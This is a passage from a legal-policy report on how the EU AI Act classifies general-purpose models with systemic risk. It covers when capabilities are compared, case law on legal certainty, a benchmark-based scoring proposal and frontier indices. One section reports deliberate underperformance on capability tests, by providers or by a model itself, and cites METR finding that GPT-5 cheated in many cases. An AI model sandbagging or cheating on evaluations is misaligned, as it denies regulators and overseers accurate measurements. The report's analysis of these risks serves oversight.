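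The online fashion shop Zalando invoked the same principle without success. The Commission had designated Zalando as a very large platform under the Digital Services Act after counting more than 83 million monthly users. Zalando argued that only about 30 million of them counted, because the rest had not seen offers from outside sellers, but it could not tell the two groups apart. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025) reports that the General Court, the EU's lower court, let the Commission count them all and rejected the argument from legal certainty. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025), a law firm's analysis, adds that legal certainty does not require rules to remove all doubt about their meaning. The Commission had never adopted the delegated act on counting users that the legislators had envisaged,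 but the judges did not think this made the rules uncertain. Zalando has appealed, partly on grounds of legal certainty, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026).

The AI Act's compute presumption is the kind of threshold that the judges in *Illumina* wanted to protect, because a provider can check it from its own records. The capability test looks more like Zalando's user count, and the Commission could cite the *Zalando* judgment if a provider complained that no official benchmarks exist. But Zalando only had to count visitors to its own website, whereas an AI provider has to compare its model with other companies' models, sometimes using only the scores those companies choose to publish. The judgment therefore helps the Commission less the more often a provider has to repeat the comparison.

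### The readings compared

The placement reading requires one comparison. It can still be a difficult one. Suppose a provider launches on a Tuesday, and on the Monday a rival released a model that seems better but that no outsider has tested. The provider may have to make a judgment on poor evidence, but after that it can budget for the duties, or for their absence, over the model's whole life. (It can also plan around them. A company that launches in the United States first and waits six months before entering the EU may find that the frontier has moved past its model. The rule would be predictable, and would reward delay.)

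On the entry-only reading, a provider has to repeat the comparison whenever it improves its model. This is more work, but the provider chooses when to upgrade and can test the new version first. But even if a model is never upgraded, researchers might discover two years after launch that it could match the most advanced models all along. The duties would then have applied from the start, although the provider could not have known. *AC-Treuhand* gives the provider some protection, because a fine depends on what the provider could foresee at the time. The Commission could insist on compliance from the discovery onwards but would struggle to punish the earlier omission.

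The continuous reading provides the least legal certainty. Any competitor's release can change a model's status, and between official measurements there may be no agreed answer on what that status is. A model can even return to the upper tier after leaving it. For example, a model that scores 60 might leave the upper tier in spring, when new rival models push the frontier to 70, and its provider might then disband the team that handled incident reports. If evaluators find in autumn that the rival models were trained on the test questions, and correct the frontier to 57, the old model is back in the upper tier. Its provider is then in breach of duties that it had good reason to think were over, because of a change it did not cause and could not have foreseen.

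Legal certainty is a strong argument for the notification-date reading. When a provider notifies, the frontier on that day is already a fact, even if the provider can still only forecast its own model's abilities. The fixed-level reading would be the most predictable if anyone had officially recorded the level of August 2024, but nobody did, and predictability is not enough to justify a reading that the wording almost excludes.

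### When the change helps the provider

Corrections like the one in the example should be rare. Nearly all changes under the continuous reading would release providers from duties, and no provider will challenge that in court. Supporters can fairly ask why legal certainty, which protects companies from unexpected burdens, should count against such changes.

Providers could, however, complain that they don't know whether their obligations have ended. The Act contains no exit procedure for most models, so on the continuous reading each provider has to decide for itself when to stop complying. Suppose the extra duties for an old model cost €2 million a year and the provider's turnover is €2 billion, which puts the maximum fine of 3% at €60 million. If the provider sees even a 10% chance that it has misjudged the frontier and will receive the maximum fine, the expected loss from stopping is €6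 million, and it is cheaper to keep complying. The release would then mostly benefit companies willing to risk a fine.

An unclear exit therefore conflicts with legal certainty, though less strongly than a new duty does. Providers would have almost no objection to a clear exit, so legal certainty is a reason to reject a reading under which exit is automatic and undated, but it gives little reason to reject exit as such.

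*Könecke* gives the continuous reading a better argument. On this view, if the Act does not clearly provide that an overtaken model keeps its status, a court should give the provider the benefit of the doubt and prefer the reading with fewer duties. The argument is good for fines but less convincing for the duties themselves, because the Court does not automatically choose the meaning that suits the regulated company. It also looks at purpose and context, and it could annul the fine while holding that the duties had continued. The Commission can only fine intentional or negligent breaches, so a provider that had documented its reasoning and told the AI Office would have a reasonable defence, although after *AC-Treuhand* it should not rely on merely having an arguable case.

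### Companies that build on the model

Losing systemic-risk status can help a model's provider but hurt its customers. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) point out that providers of models without systemic risk have no duties to monitor them after launch comparable to those for models with systemic risk. These providers and the companies that build on their models also don't have to share information about serious incidents with each other.

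A company that sells a tutoring app built on a leading model illustrates the problem. On the continuous reading, another company's release of a better model could immediately end the model provider's duty to track and report incidents, and nobody would have to tell the app's developers. They would still receive the basic technical documentation, unless the model falls under the exemption for open models, which applies again once a model leaves the upper tier. In that case, the release could also end the developers' right to updated documentation.

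This is a real disadvantage for the developers, but probably not a breach of legal certainty. No authority has given them a precise assurance that the model would keep its status, and the provider owes its incident reports to regulators, not to developers. They can also ask for documentation and warnings in their contracts, although a small developer has little power to negotiate with a large AI company. Their interest is better understood as another reason to prefer a stable status, or at least a public one they can look up.

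### How product law fixes the date

EU product law has dealt with a similar problem for decades, usually by fixing a date for the assessment. In its handbook, *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), the European Commission calls placement on the market "the most decisive point in time". A toaster that met the rules when its manufacturer first supplied it can stay on sale even if legislators later tighten them, unless they provide otherwise.

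The AI Act borrows much of its vocabulary from these laws, including "placing on the market", which gives the placement reading decent support. But in product law the date applies to each individual item, not to the type. If a factory is still making the same toaster in 2026, the new units have to meet the 2026 rules. If the same approach applied to an AI model that customers keep signing up for, each new customer could count as a new placement, which would come close to the continuous reading.

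That is probably the wrong analogy. Article 3(9) of the Act refers to the first making available of a "model", and there is only one model, however many people use it. Paying to use a model on the provider's servers is also more like renting a machine than buying one. The European Commission notes that repeatedly renting out the same product does not count as placing it on the market again.

Under the handbook, a software update can also make a product "substantially modified", and so possibly new, if it changes the product's original functions, type or performance in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. Model Y's upgrade in the invented example might give it a new placement date under this rule, but the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models rule that out. The test also depends on what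 the manufacturer foresaw, and AI companies nearly always expect to improve their models.

Product liability law is closer to Article 3(64), because its standard also advances over time. Under the 1985 directive, a producer can escape liability for a defect by proving that scientific and technical knowledge "at the time when he put the product into circulation" did not allow anyone to discover it. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the Commission argued before the Court of Justice that British law had made this defence easier to prove by asking what a producer of similar goods might be expected to discover. The Court dismissed the action but explained that the directive's test refers to the most advanced knowledge, whatever the practice in the producer's industry, provided that knowledge was accessible when the product was put into circulation.

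The condition that knowledge must be accessible is useful under any reading of the AI Act. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court in the case, compared a study in an international English-language journal with one that a researcher in Manchuria publishes in Chinese in a local journal. He thought it unrealistic to expect producers elsewhere to know about the second. It would similarly be unfair to judge a model against abilities that only a rival's engineers know about. The word "recorded" in Article 3(64) allows a court to exclude such abilities.

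The case is less helpful as evidence about the date. The 1985 directive specifies the date, which shows that legislators knew how to attach one to a moving standard, but the AI Act does not specify one. The defence also concerns blame, and a producer can only be blamed for missing a defect at a time when it could still have acted. Classification instead determines what a provider has to do from now on.

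The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, replaces the old rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product and extends the period that counts for the defence. The manufacturer now has to show that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on the market or while it was still within the manufacturer's control, which includes the ability to supply updates. A manufacturer that can still update its product therefore has to keep track of new scientific knowledge that could reveal a defect.

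Many AI models fit this description well. A company that runs a model on its own servers can retrain it, add filters or switch it off at any time. It has far more control than the maker of an ordinary product has after sale, so a single assessment at launch seems insufficient. A company that has published the weights has lost most of that control, and its model is more like an ordinary product that has been sold. This might suggest a continuous comparison for hosted models and a single one for downloadable models.

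But a moving date would have the opposite effect under the AI Act. In liability law, a later date makes the manufacturer's position harder because knowledge grows, whereas under the Act it would make the position of an existing model's provider easier because the frontier rises. If a court copied the moving date into the Act, the companies with the most control over their models would be the first to lose their duties. The new directive's principle that responsibility lasts as long as control fits the entry-only reading much better.

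Both liability directives also provide that a product is not defective merely because a better one later comes onto the market. This rule does not settle when high-impact capabilities are judged, because it protects manufacturers and defectiveness is a different concept. It is still the closest EU product law comes to addressing overtaken products, and under it a competitor's progress does not by itself change a product's legal position.

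### Moving the standard on fixed dates

Bertuzzi describes the overdue review of the compute threshold as an early test of how adaptable regulation fits with legal predictability. A compromise could provide some of both. The standard would keep rising with the most advanced models, but an existing model would leave the upper tier only on a published date or by a formal decision.

With published dates, the Commission might announce a cut-off score every January and July. If the January figure is 50, a model with 55 stays in the upper tier until the end of June, whatever rivals release in the meantime. If the July figure is 70, the model leaves the tier on 1 July, and its provider and customers know it. A model upgraded from 48 to 60 in March would enter the tier at once, because its provider can compare the new score with the published cut-off. The drawback is some inaccuracy, since a mediocre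 new model that scores 52 in May would be in the upper tier for a few weeks only because the cut-off was out of date.

A formal decision would allow the Commission to consider more than a model's score. It could keep an overtaken model in the tier because millions of people still use it, or remove one that hardly anyone uses, which suits the purpose of the rules better than a fixed schedule. The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act already use such decisions. But the AI Office would need staff to handle them, and without a deadline a provider could wait indefinitely for a reply. The provider would know its duties, as legal certainty requires, but have little idea when they would end.

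The two versions need different legal bases. A cut-off score with a period of validity fits reasonably well under the Commission's power in Article 51(3) to update thresholds and benchmarks by delegated act. Guidelines would not be enough to make the score binding. In September 2025, the General Court annulled the Commission's supervisory fees for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the individual fee decisions. The method belonged in a delegated act because it was "an essential and indispensable element" of the fee (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Services Act*, 2025).

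The two judgments are compatible. A provider may have to manage without an official method, but to impose one, the Commission must use the procedure the legislators laid down. For the AI Act, it would be sensible to put the method and the dates in one delegated act and let the AI Office calculate each new score from them. A separate delegated act for every score would be slow, since Parliament and the Council have three months to object to each one and can extend that to six.

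A formal exit decision is harder to base on the Act's current text. Article 51(3) does not mention procedures for ending a model's systemic-risk status. On the continuous reading, a delegated act that kept models in the tier after newer ones had overtaken them, until the Commission decided to remove them, would add duties that the AI Act does not impose. On the entry-only reading, the same delegated act would let models leave the tier in a way the AI Act does not provide for. Either way, the Commission would be changing an essential element of the Act, which EU treaty law reserves to the legislators.

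The Commission could try to reach the same result by interpretation, applying the reassessment procedure in Article 52(5) to all models by analogy. *Illumina* makes that risky. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the Court stressed that the merger rules have their own mechanism for revising thresholds, and that it is for legislators to fill gaps in their coverage. But the Commission had widened its powers over companies in that case, whereas here it would mostly benefit them, so a provider would have little reason to sue. A competitor or consumer group might want to, but could find it hard to get standing.

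For now, the Commission could use its guidelines to promise not to fine a provider that stops after receiving written confirmation from the AI Office. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a cartel case, the Court held that an authority that publishes rules for its own conduct may not depart from them without good reason. Such a promise would give providers most of the security they need, but it would not change the legal status of their models. For that, Parliament and the Council would have to amend Article 52(5) to cover every model in the upper tier, preferably with a deadline for the Commission's answer.

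## Measuring which models are the most advanced

The Commission needs a way to measure the capabilities of the most advanced models before it can publish a cut-off score or confirm that a model has fallen behind. Article 51 does not specify how to do this. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, by the AI researchers Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), is the most detailed proposal so far. It is one of the six outside reports that the Joint Research Centre published in October 2025.

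The study is expert opinion, and the series editors warn against treating it as the Commission's view or their own. The three researchers leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying models under the Act.

### From benchmark results to one score

The first step is to choose benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Hobbhahn and colleagues look for benchmarks that are widely accepted, test general abilities and take no more than roughly $1,000 and three days of one person's work to run. A benchmark must also leave room for improvement. They count it as saturated once the three most capable models score within one percentage point of the maximum.

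The paper proposes six benchmarks and uses four of them in a worked example with 33 models. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with ten possible answers each. GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 is the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems, and HumanEval tests whether a model can write short programs. The example leaves out the two benchmarks that test longer practical work in software and machine learning, so it does not measure how well a model works as an agent.

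The second step is to standardise the results. Models' scores are more spread out on some benchmarks than on others, so a lead of ten percentage points can be large on one and ordinary on another. For each benchmark, the researchers subtract the average score of the 33 models from each model's score and divide the difference by a measure of the spread.

The third step uses principal component analysis to reduce each model's four standardised results to one number. With only two benchmarks, each model would be a dot on a graph. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the other, so the dots would form a long, sloping cloud. The first principal component is the line along the length of the cloud, the direction in which the models differ most, and a model's score is its position along that line. The calculation is the same with four benchmarks, but in four dimensions. Hobbhahn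 and colleagues interpret this score as a measure of general capability.

Once the averages, spreads and direction are fixed, Hobbhahn and colleagues can simplify the calculation to one formula. M, G, L and H stand for a model's results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, each entered as a number between 0 and 1:

Score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

A score of zero is the average score of the 33 models. GPQA-diamond has the largest coefficient because models' results vary least on it, not because it is treated as the most important. Once the results are standardised, each benchmark has between 23% and 26% of the total weight.

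For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the calculation is as follows:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o's result | Coefficient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.735 | 2.60 | 1.9110 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.439 | 3.27 | 1.4355 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.476 | 2.30 | 1.0948 |
| HumanEval | 0.902 | 1.98 | 1.7860 |
| Sum | | | 6.2273 |

Subtracting 5.25 gives 0.977, but the study's own table has 0.993. The gap comes from rounding the published coefficients to two decimals and the results to three, which together can shift GPT-4o's score by up to about 0.023. This is harmless in an example but would matter in a legal test, because a provider using the rounded formula would calculate a score for GPT-4o below the published 0.993.

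### The reference model and its date

The last step is to set the cut-off at the score of a reference model that the regulator considers to be on the border of the upper tier. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o, but they call that choice arbitrary and leave the actual choice to the enforcement authority. They add that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic in July 2025.

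The 33 models include neither of those two, but they do include o1-preview, an early version of o1. The researchers do not use o1-preview as a cut-off, so the last column of this table only illustrates the effect of a later reference model. The table shows the ten highest scores.

| Model | Score | Reaches GPT-4o's 0.993 | Reaches o1-preview's 2.792 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 3.107 | Yes | Yes |
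| o1-preview | 2.792 | Yes | Yes |
| o1-mini | 2.525 | Yes | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 002) | 2.099 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.827 | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.779 | Yes | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (version 002) | 1.337 | Yes | No |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.108 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 0.993 | Yes | No |
| Mistral Large (November 2024) | 0.942 | No | No |

Nine models qualify with GPT-4o as the reference and two with o1-preview. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1-preview in September 2024, and each had the highest score of any model in the table released by then. The rule is therefore the same in both columns, and only its date has moved, by four months. (The Act refers to the most advanced "models", so a regulator would probably set the bar somewhat below the leader on either date. More models would then qualify, but the bar would still rise between May and September.)

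The choice of date matters much more here than the choice of statistic. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a simpler alternative in which every benchmark is put on a scale from 0 to 1 and the results are averaged. A plain average of the four results puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o and the same two at or above o1-preview.

### Updates every six months

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend revising the benchmarks, the cut-off and the testing instructions every six months. They would set the new cut-off between the weakest model that still belongs to the most advanced group and the strongest one that does not. They write that existing models that fall below a higher cut-off "may no longer be considered to have high-impact capabilities". A lower cut-off could bring models back in, but they consider that unlikely because capabilities keep improving.

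This is the continuous reading, applied every six months. It resembles the compromise in which the Commission announces a new score every January and July. So at least one group of experts working for the Commission's research service found it natural for models to drop out.

But a technical proposal cannot settle what the law means. The proposal quotes the definition in Article 3(64) but does not discuss which date it refers to. Its method also works if capabilities are judged at market placement. The regulator would keep a record of past cut-offs and compare each model with the one in force on its launch day. The Commission's guidelines use the time of notification when a provider contests its classification.

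Judging capabilities continuously requires more testing than judging them at market placement. When the regulator replaces a benchmark, someone has to run the new one on old models. That is easy while the provider still offers a model, but difficult if the provider has withdrawn it and deleted the software that ran it. If capabilities are judged only at placement, one good set of results from around launch is enough.

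The scale also changes over time. If the regulator adds the 2026 models to the table and recalculates, the averages rise and every older model's score falls, even though those models have not changed. A score of 1.1 therefore means little without the date of the table used to calculate it. To apply the placement or entry-only reading, a regulator would have to archive the formula along with the cut-off.

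### Errors, saturation and deliberate underperformance

The worked example is a proof of concept, and Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that it has "many known failures". The clearest is that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, kept running out of its allowance of text before giving an answer. It came 31st out of 33 with a score of −2.658, below the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Epoch AI's own index gives DeepSeek-R1 139.7 points and o1-preview 135.8, so DeepSeek-R1 might well have reached even the higher cut-off if the test had worked.

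Other rows look wrong too. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scores 0.733 on the hard mathematics problems, slightly more than o1-preview, but only 0.083 on MMLU-Pro. The researchers estimated a few missing results statistically, which may explain this score. Such errors affect more than one row because the averages and coefficients depend on all 33 models.

The first principal component captures only 69% of the variation in the models' results, the second 18% and the third 6%, so a single score leaves out some of the differences between models. Of the top two models, o3-mini has the higher overall score, mainly because it is far better at mathematics (0.952 against 0.730), but o1-preview does better on MMLU-Pro and the science questions. Which of them is more advanced depends on what one wants a model to do.

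Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how stable the ranking is with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. Leaving out any one benchmark gave values between 0.91 and 0.93, and adding random errors of about five percentage points gave 0.91. They consider this robust enough for practical purposes. The ranking as a whole probably is, but the legal consequences depend on whether a model falls above or below a single cutoff. Mistral Large scored 0.051 below GPT-4o, and 1.6 percentage points more on GPQA-diamond would have closed that gap.

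The formula also can no longer separate the leading models once several of them approach the maximum score, and a model that is well behind in harder work may then appear to match them. A model with perfect results on all four tests would score 4.90, and o3-mini had already reached 3.11 by early 2025. The researchers thought in 2025 that HumanEval might already be too easy to separate the leading models. Perfect results also affect newer indices. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that Epoch's scores depend on how the calculation treats them.

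Finally, a provider that wants to avoid the extra duties has a reason to make its model score low. It could train the model to fail certain tests, or run the tests with poor tools that hide the model's real ability. A small drop in performance may be enough to change a model's ranking. For example, Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.115 higher than GPT-4o, but would have scored lower than GPT-4o if its GPQA-diamond result had been four percentage points worse.

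Hobbhahn and colleagues propose detailed testing instructions, a ban on training on the test questions, and a rule that the regulator's result prevails if the regulator gets substantially better performance with the same methods. They also expect reputation to discourage providers from understating scores, since a low score makes a model look weak to customers. That should work for a new flagship model, but less well for the older models that the continuous reading would keep retesting, because nobody buys a two-year-old model for its benchmark scores.

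A model could also underperform without its provider's knowledge. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked for this before the release of GPT-5 by having an AI system review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not deliberately underperforming, but it also found many cases of the model cheating.

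### A protein model outside the scale

A single general score can miss a specialised model such as ESM3, which scientists use to design proteins. Given part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, ESM3 fills in the rest. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) think it could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. They call these judgements subjective and cite other researchers who doubt that today's biological tools add much to the real risk.

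ESM3 does not accept questions in human language, so it cannot be evaluated on MMLU-Pro or the other three tests. To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest stopping the evaluation of any model that scores below about 65% on MMLU-Pro, so ESM3 would be excluded at that first stage. The compute presumption does not cover it either, because its training used 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the threshold.

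The Act may allow protein models to be measured separately. Besides thresholds for each modality, Annex XIII mentions specific types of inputs and outputs, such as biological sequences. The Commission might set a threshold for biological sequences too, though the annex does not mention one. Protein models would then have their own frontier and reference model. A protein model might stay among the best of its kind for years while language models overtook one another every few weeks, so the date of comparison would matter less for protein models.

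Better benchmarks alone would not bring ESM3 into the upper tier. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose only if it can generate language, and Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 probably falls outside the whole chapter for that reason. A language model with unusual biological skills is a more practical concern for the capability test. It would count as general-purpose, but mediocre results in mathematics and programming could pull its overall score below the cut-off.

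### The frontier since October 2025

Several organisations now track the most advanced models with newer tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, using a statistical model that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes. A regulator could use the index to compare GPT-4o with a model from 2026 without running every new test on GPT-4o.

The index has risen quickly since the Joint Research Centre study:

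| Date | Leading model on the index | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 |
| October 2025, when the study appeared | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

The last figure comes from Bogaart and colleagues, and the others from Epoch AI's data of September 2026. Epoch changed its scoring method in between, but this moved stronger models' scores by only about one point on average. The frontier therefore rose by about 24 points in the 13 months after the study appeared, faster than the average of 14 points a year that Epoch calculated for September 2024 to June 2026.

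Even at 14 points a year, the frontier rises seven points between six-monthly updates. The gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview on the same index is also seven points, and in the study's table that gap was enough to cut the number of qualifying models from nine to two. Updating every six months is therefore not excessive, and a single update could move a model from well inside the upper tier to outside it.

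How fast models drop out also depends on how far below the leading model the regulator sets the cut-off. For July 2025, the study suggests o1 (142.7 points) or Claude Sonnet 4 (142.3), both about five points below the leader at the time, o3-pro. By the end of that month, companies had released eleven models and versions that reached Claude Sonnet 4's level. By March 2026 even GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, had passed it with 146.3, so a cut-off soon stops identifying the most advanced models unless the regulator updates it.

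If only the best model counted, a model would rarely keep the status for long under the continuous reading. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model on Epoch's index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that a model typically stays on top for about seven weeks, compared with about a year for GPT-4.

Organisations that measure AI capabilities also disagree about whether one model has matched another. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, gave Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra the same top score of 53 in September 2026. On Epoch's index, Fable 5.1 has 166 points and Astra has 169, and Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that Astra is more capable at 99%. If Astra were the reference model, Fable 5.1 would match it on Artificial Analysis's index but almost certainly not on Epoch's. The law does not specify which index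 to use or how sure an evaluator has to be.

Epoch is less certain about Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, giving a 72% probability that Astra is ahead. A regulator could treat a model as overtaken only if it is demonstrably weaker, in which case Opus 5.5 would still count as having high-impact capabilities. It could also require proof that the model is at least as good, which Opus 5.5 would probably fail to meet. The choice of standard is separate from the choice of date, but it matters most under the continuous reading, which requires a new assessment after every major release.

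METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the time horizon on mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, so it would more than triple between two six-monthly updates. But a tenfold increase does not represent the same gain in ability at every task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) calculates that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

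The recent acceleration may also be narrower than it appears from a single index. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration in three of four measures, mainly in programming and mathematics. A model that has fallen far behind in those fields could still be close to the best at answering medical questions, for example. Leading an index also does not make a model good at everything. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that neither of the top two models on Epoch's index met the institute's standard for an employee on the institute's own work tasks.

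Keeping the measurements up to date is becoming expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks could easily cost more than a million dollars. That covers 3,200 hours of specialist work but not the writing of the tasks. A regulator that revised its benchmarks every six months could borrow tests from companies and research institutes, but Hobbhahn and colleagues want providers to be able to run the tests themselves, which requires public questions. Artificial Analysis, by contrast, has added a test with private questions, which developers cannot train on.

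## Consequences for models released in 2024 and 2025

The rules on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, when many leading models were already on sale and rivals had overtaken some of them. Under paragraph 3 of *Article 111* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), providers of these older models must "take the necessary steps" to comply by 2 August 2027. Providers of later models had to comply from launch, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026.

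### Two extra years for older models

The 2026 amendments, as published on EUR-Lex, changed paragraph 2 of Article 111 and added a paragraph 4, but left paragraph 3 unchanged. Paragraph 2 exempts older high-risk AI systems, other than those meant for public authorities, unless their design changes significantly after the rules start to apply. Paragraph 3 contains no such exemption, so the provider of a 2024 model must comply in 2027 even if it has not changed the model since launch.

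The legislators therefore expected models at least two years old to matter in August 2027. This is slight evidence against the continuous reading, under which hardly any model of that age would still be capable enough to trigger the extra duties. The evidence is only slight because the basic duties in Article 53 apply to every general-purpose model, so paragraph 3 would still apply to many models even if no old model were left in the upper tier.

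In the last part of its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission promises to support providers of older models. They need not retrain a model, or make it unlearn data, where this is impossible for past actions, where information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify such gaps in their copyright policy and training summary. The Commission does not say in this passage which year's frontier an older model should be compared with.

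The extra time to comply covers older models "throughout their entire lifecycle", and the Commission counts a provider's later work on a model as part of that lifecycle. A provider could therefore launch a model in July 2025, improve it greatly in 2026, and still have until August 2027.

A company that modifies another company's model may face a different deadline from the original provider. According to *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, both companies have until 2027 to comply if the original and modified versions came out before the cut-off date, and neither gets extra time if both versions came out afterwards. The answer is less clear when only the original came out before the cut-off. A company that heavily retrains a 2024 model in 2026 may become the provider of a new model, launched after the cut-off. It would then seem to have duties at once,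 a year before the company that built the original.

### A launch date before the rules existed

The placement reading judges a model as of its launch date. A model launched in May 2024 came out before the Act entered into force, and so before the classification rules applied. A court could still use the actual launch date, or it could treat every model released before 2 August 2025 as if its provider had placed it on the market on that date.

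The actual date of placement fits the text better. A model can be placed on the market even when no classification rule exists, and Article 111(3) describes older models as having "been placed on the market" before the cut-off. Using a past event to decide who has future duties also isn't retroactive in the sense the Court of Justice objected to in *Racke*, because it doesn't require anyone to have complied in 2024.

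The drawback of using the actual launch date is that evidence may be hard to find. In 2024, providers had no legal reason to record how their models compared with rivals, and by 2027 some of those rivals may no longer be available for testing. Treating the models as launched in August 2025 would make the comparison easier, but it would also change the results. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4o ranked first when it launched but was nearly 20 points behind by August 2025, so it would be in the upper tier only if judged at its actual launch date.

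The same difficulty is more serious for the entry-only reading, because its supporters have to argue that classification is a lasting act, and nobody could classify a model in May 2024. They can still count a model's early lead by arguing that the definition describes a fact about the model and that legislators attached duties to that fact later. Or they can count only the period since 2 August 2025, in which case a model that had already fallen behind by then never entered the tier. This report has so far defined the reading in the first way, but the second is also defensible.

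On the notification-date reading, the outcome depends on when the provider of an older model has to notify. Under the guidelines, providers are to notify within two weeks of 2 August 2025, but only about models they intended to launch after that date. Notification is one of the Act's obligations, so Article 111(3) should postpone it to August 2027 for older models, along with the rest. A model launched in May 2024 could then be compared with the most advanced models available more than three years later, which would be much more capable.

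### GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and has not published its training compute. Epoch AI estimates it at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, based on benchmark scores. Even if that estimate is too high by a factor of 2.2, the method's average error, the model's training compute would be 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still above the threshold. The presumption therefore probably applies.

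GPT-4o led Epoch's index at launch, so it met the placement test. By September 2024, o1-mini had overtaken it, and by November 2026 the leading model was about 45 points ahead. On the entry-only reading, GPT-4o is in the upper tier if its early lead counts. On the continuous reading, it had probably left that tier by autumn 2024, almost a year before the rules applied. On the notification-date reading, it was never in the tier, because OpenAI could not have notified anyone before August 2025, and by then the model was far behind.

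Llama 3.1 405B followed on 23 July 2024. Meta disclosed its training compute, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and an outsider can check the figure. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens give

6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The European Commission allows an error of 30% in such estimates. Even a figure 30% lower would be more than twice the threshold, so the presumption applies.

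It is less clear whether Llama 3.1 405B was among the most advanced models. In Meta's own tests it scored close to GPT-4o, with 73.8% against 76.6% on a set of mathematics problems. Hobbhahn and colleagues found a wider gap, with an overall score of 0.523 against 0.993. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also come out a month earlier and was stronger than GPT-4o on many tests. Llama was in the group if "the most advanced models" means roughly the best half-dozen, but not if it means the best two or three. This matters under the placement and entry-only readings, but under the continuous reading it stopped mattering long ago.

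If Meta left the upper tier, it would be freed only from the extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. It would still have to produce the documentation. Open models in the lower tier are exempt from the documentation duties, but under the guidelines a licence does not qualify if it contains restrictions triggered by user numbers, and Meta's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

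Those duties could still be a nuisance. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code of Practice. The Commission expects companies that do not sign to explain how their own measures meet the Act's requirements, for instance by comparing them with the Code. It also warns that these companies may receive more requests for information throughout a model's life.

### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December 2024. It used far less compute than the other two, partly because only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active for any given token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the same calculation gives

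6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

about a third of the threshold.

The guidelines also describe a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed used. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million hours of chip time, or about 10^10 seconds. To reach 10^25 FLOP, each chip would have needed to average about 10^15 operations a second. That is roughly the theoretical maximum of DeepSeek's chips at 16-bit precision and half their maximum at the 8-bit precision it used for much of the work. Training runs rarely get near such rates, so both methods put the model below 10^25 FLOP, provided that DeepSeek's figures are accurate.

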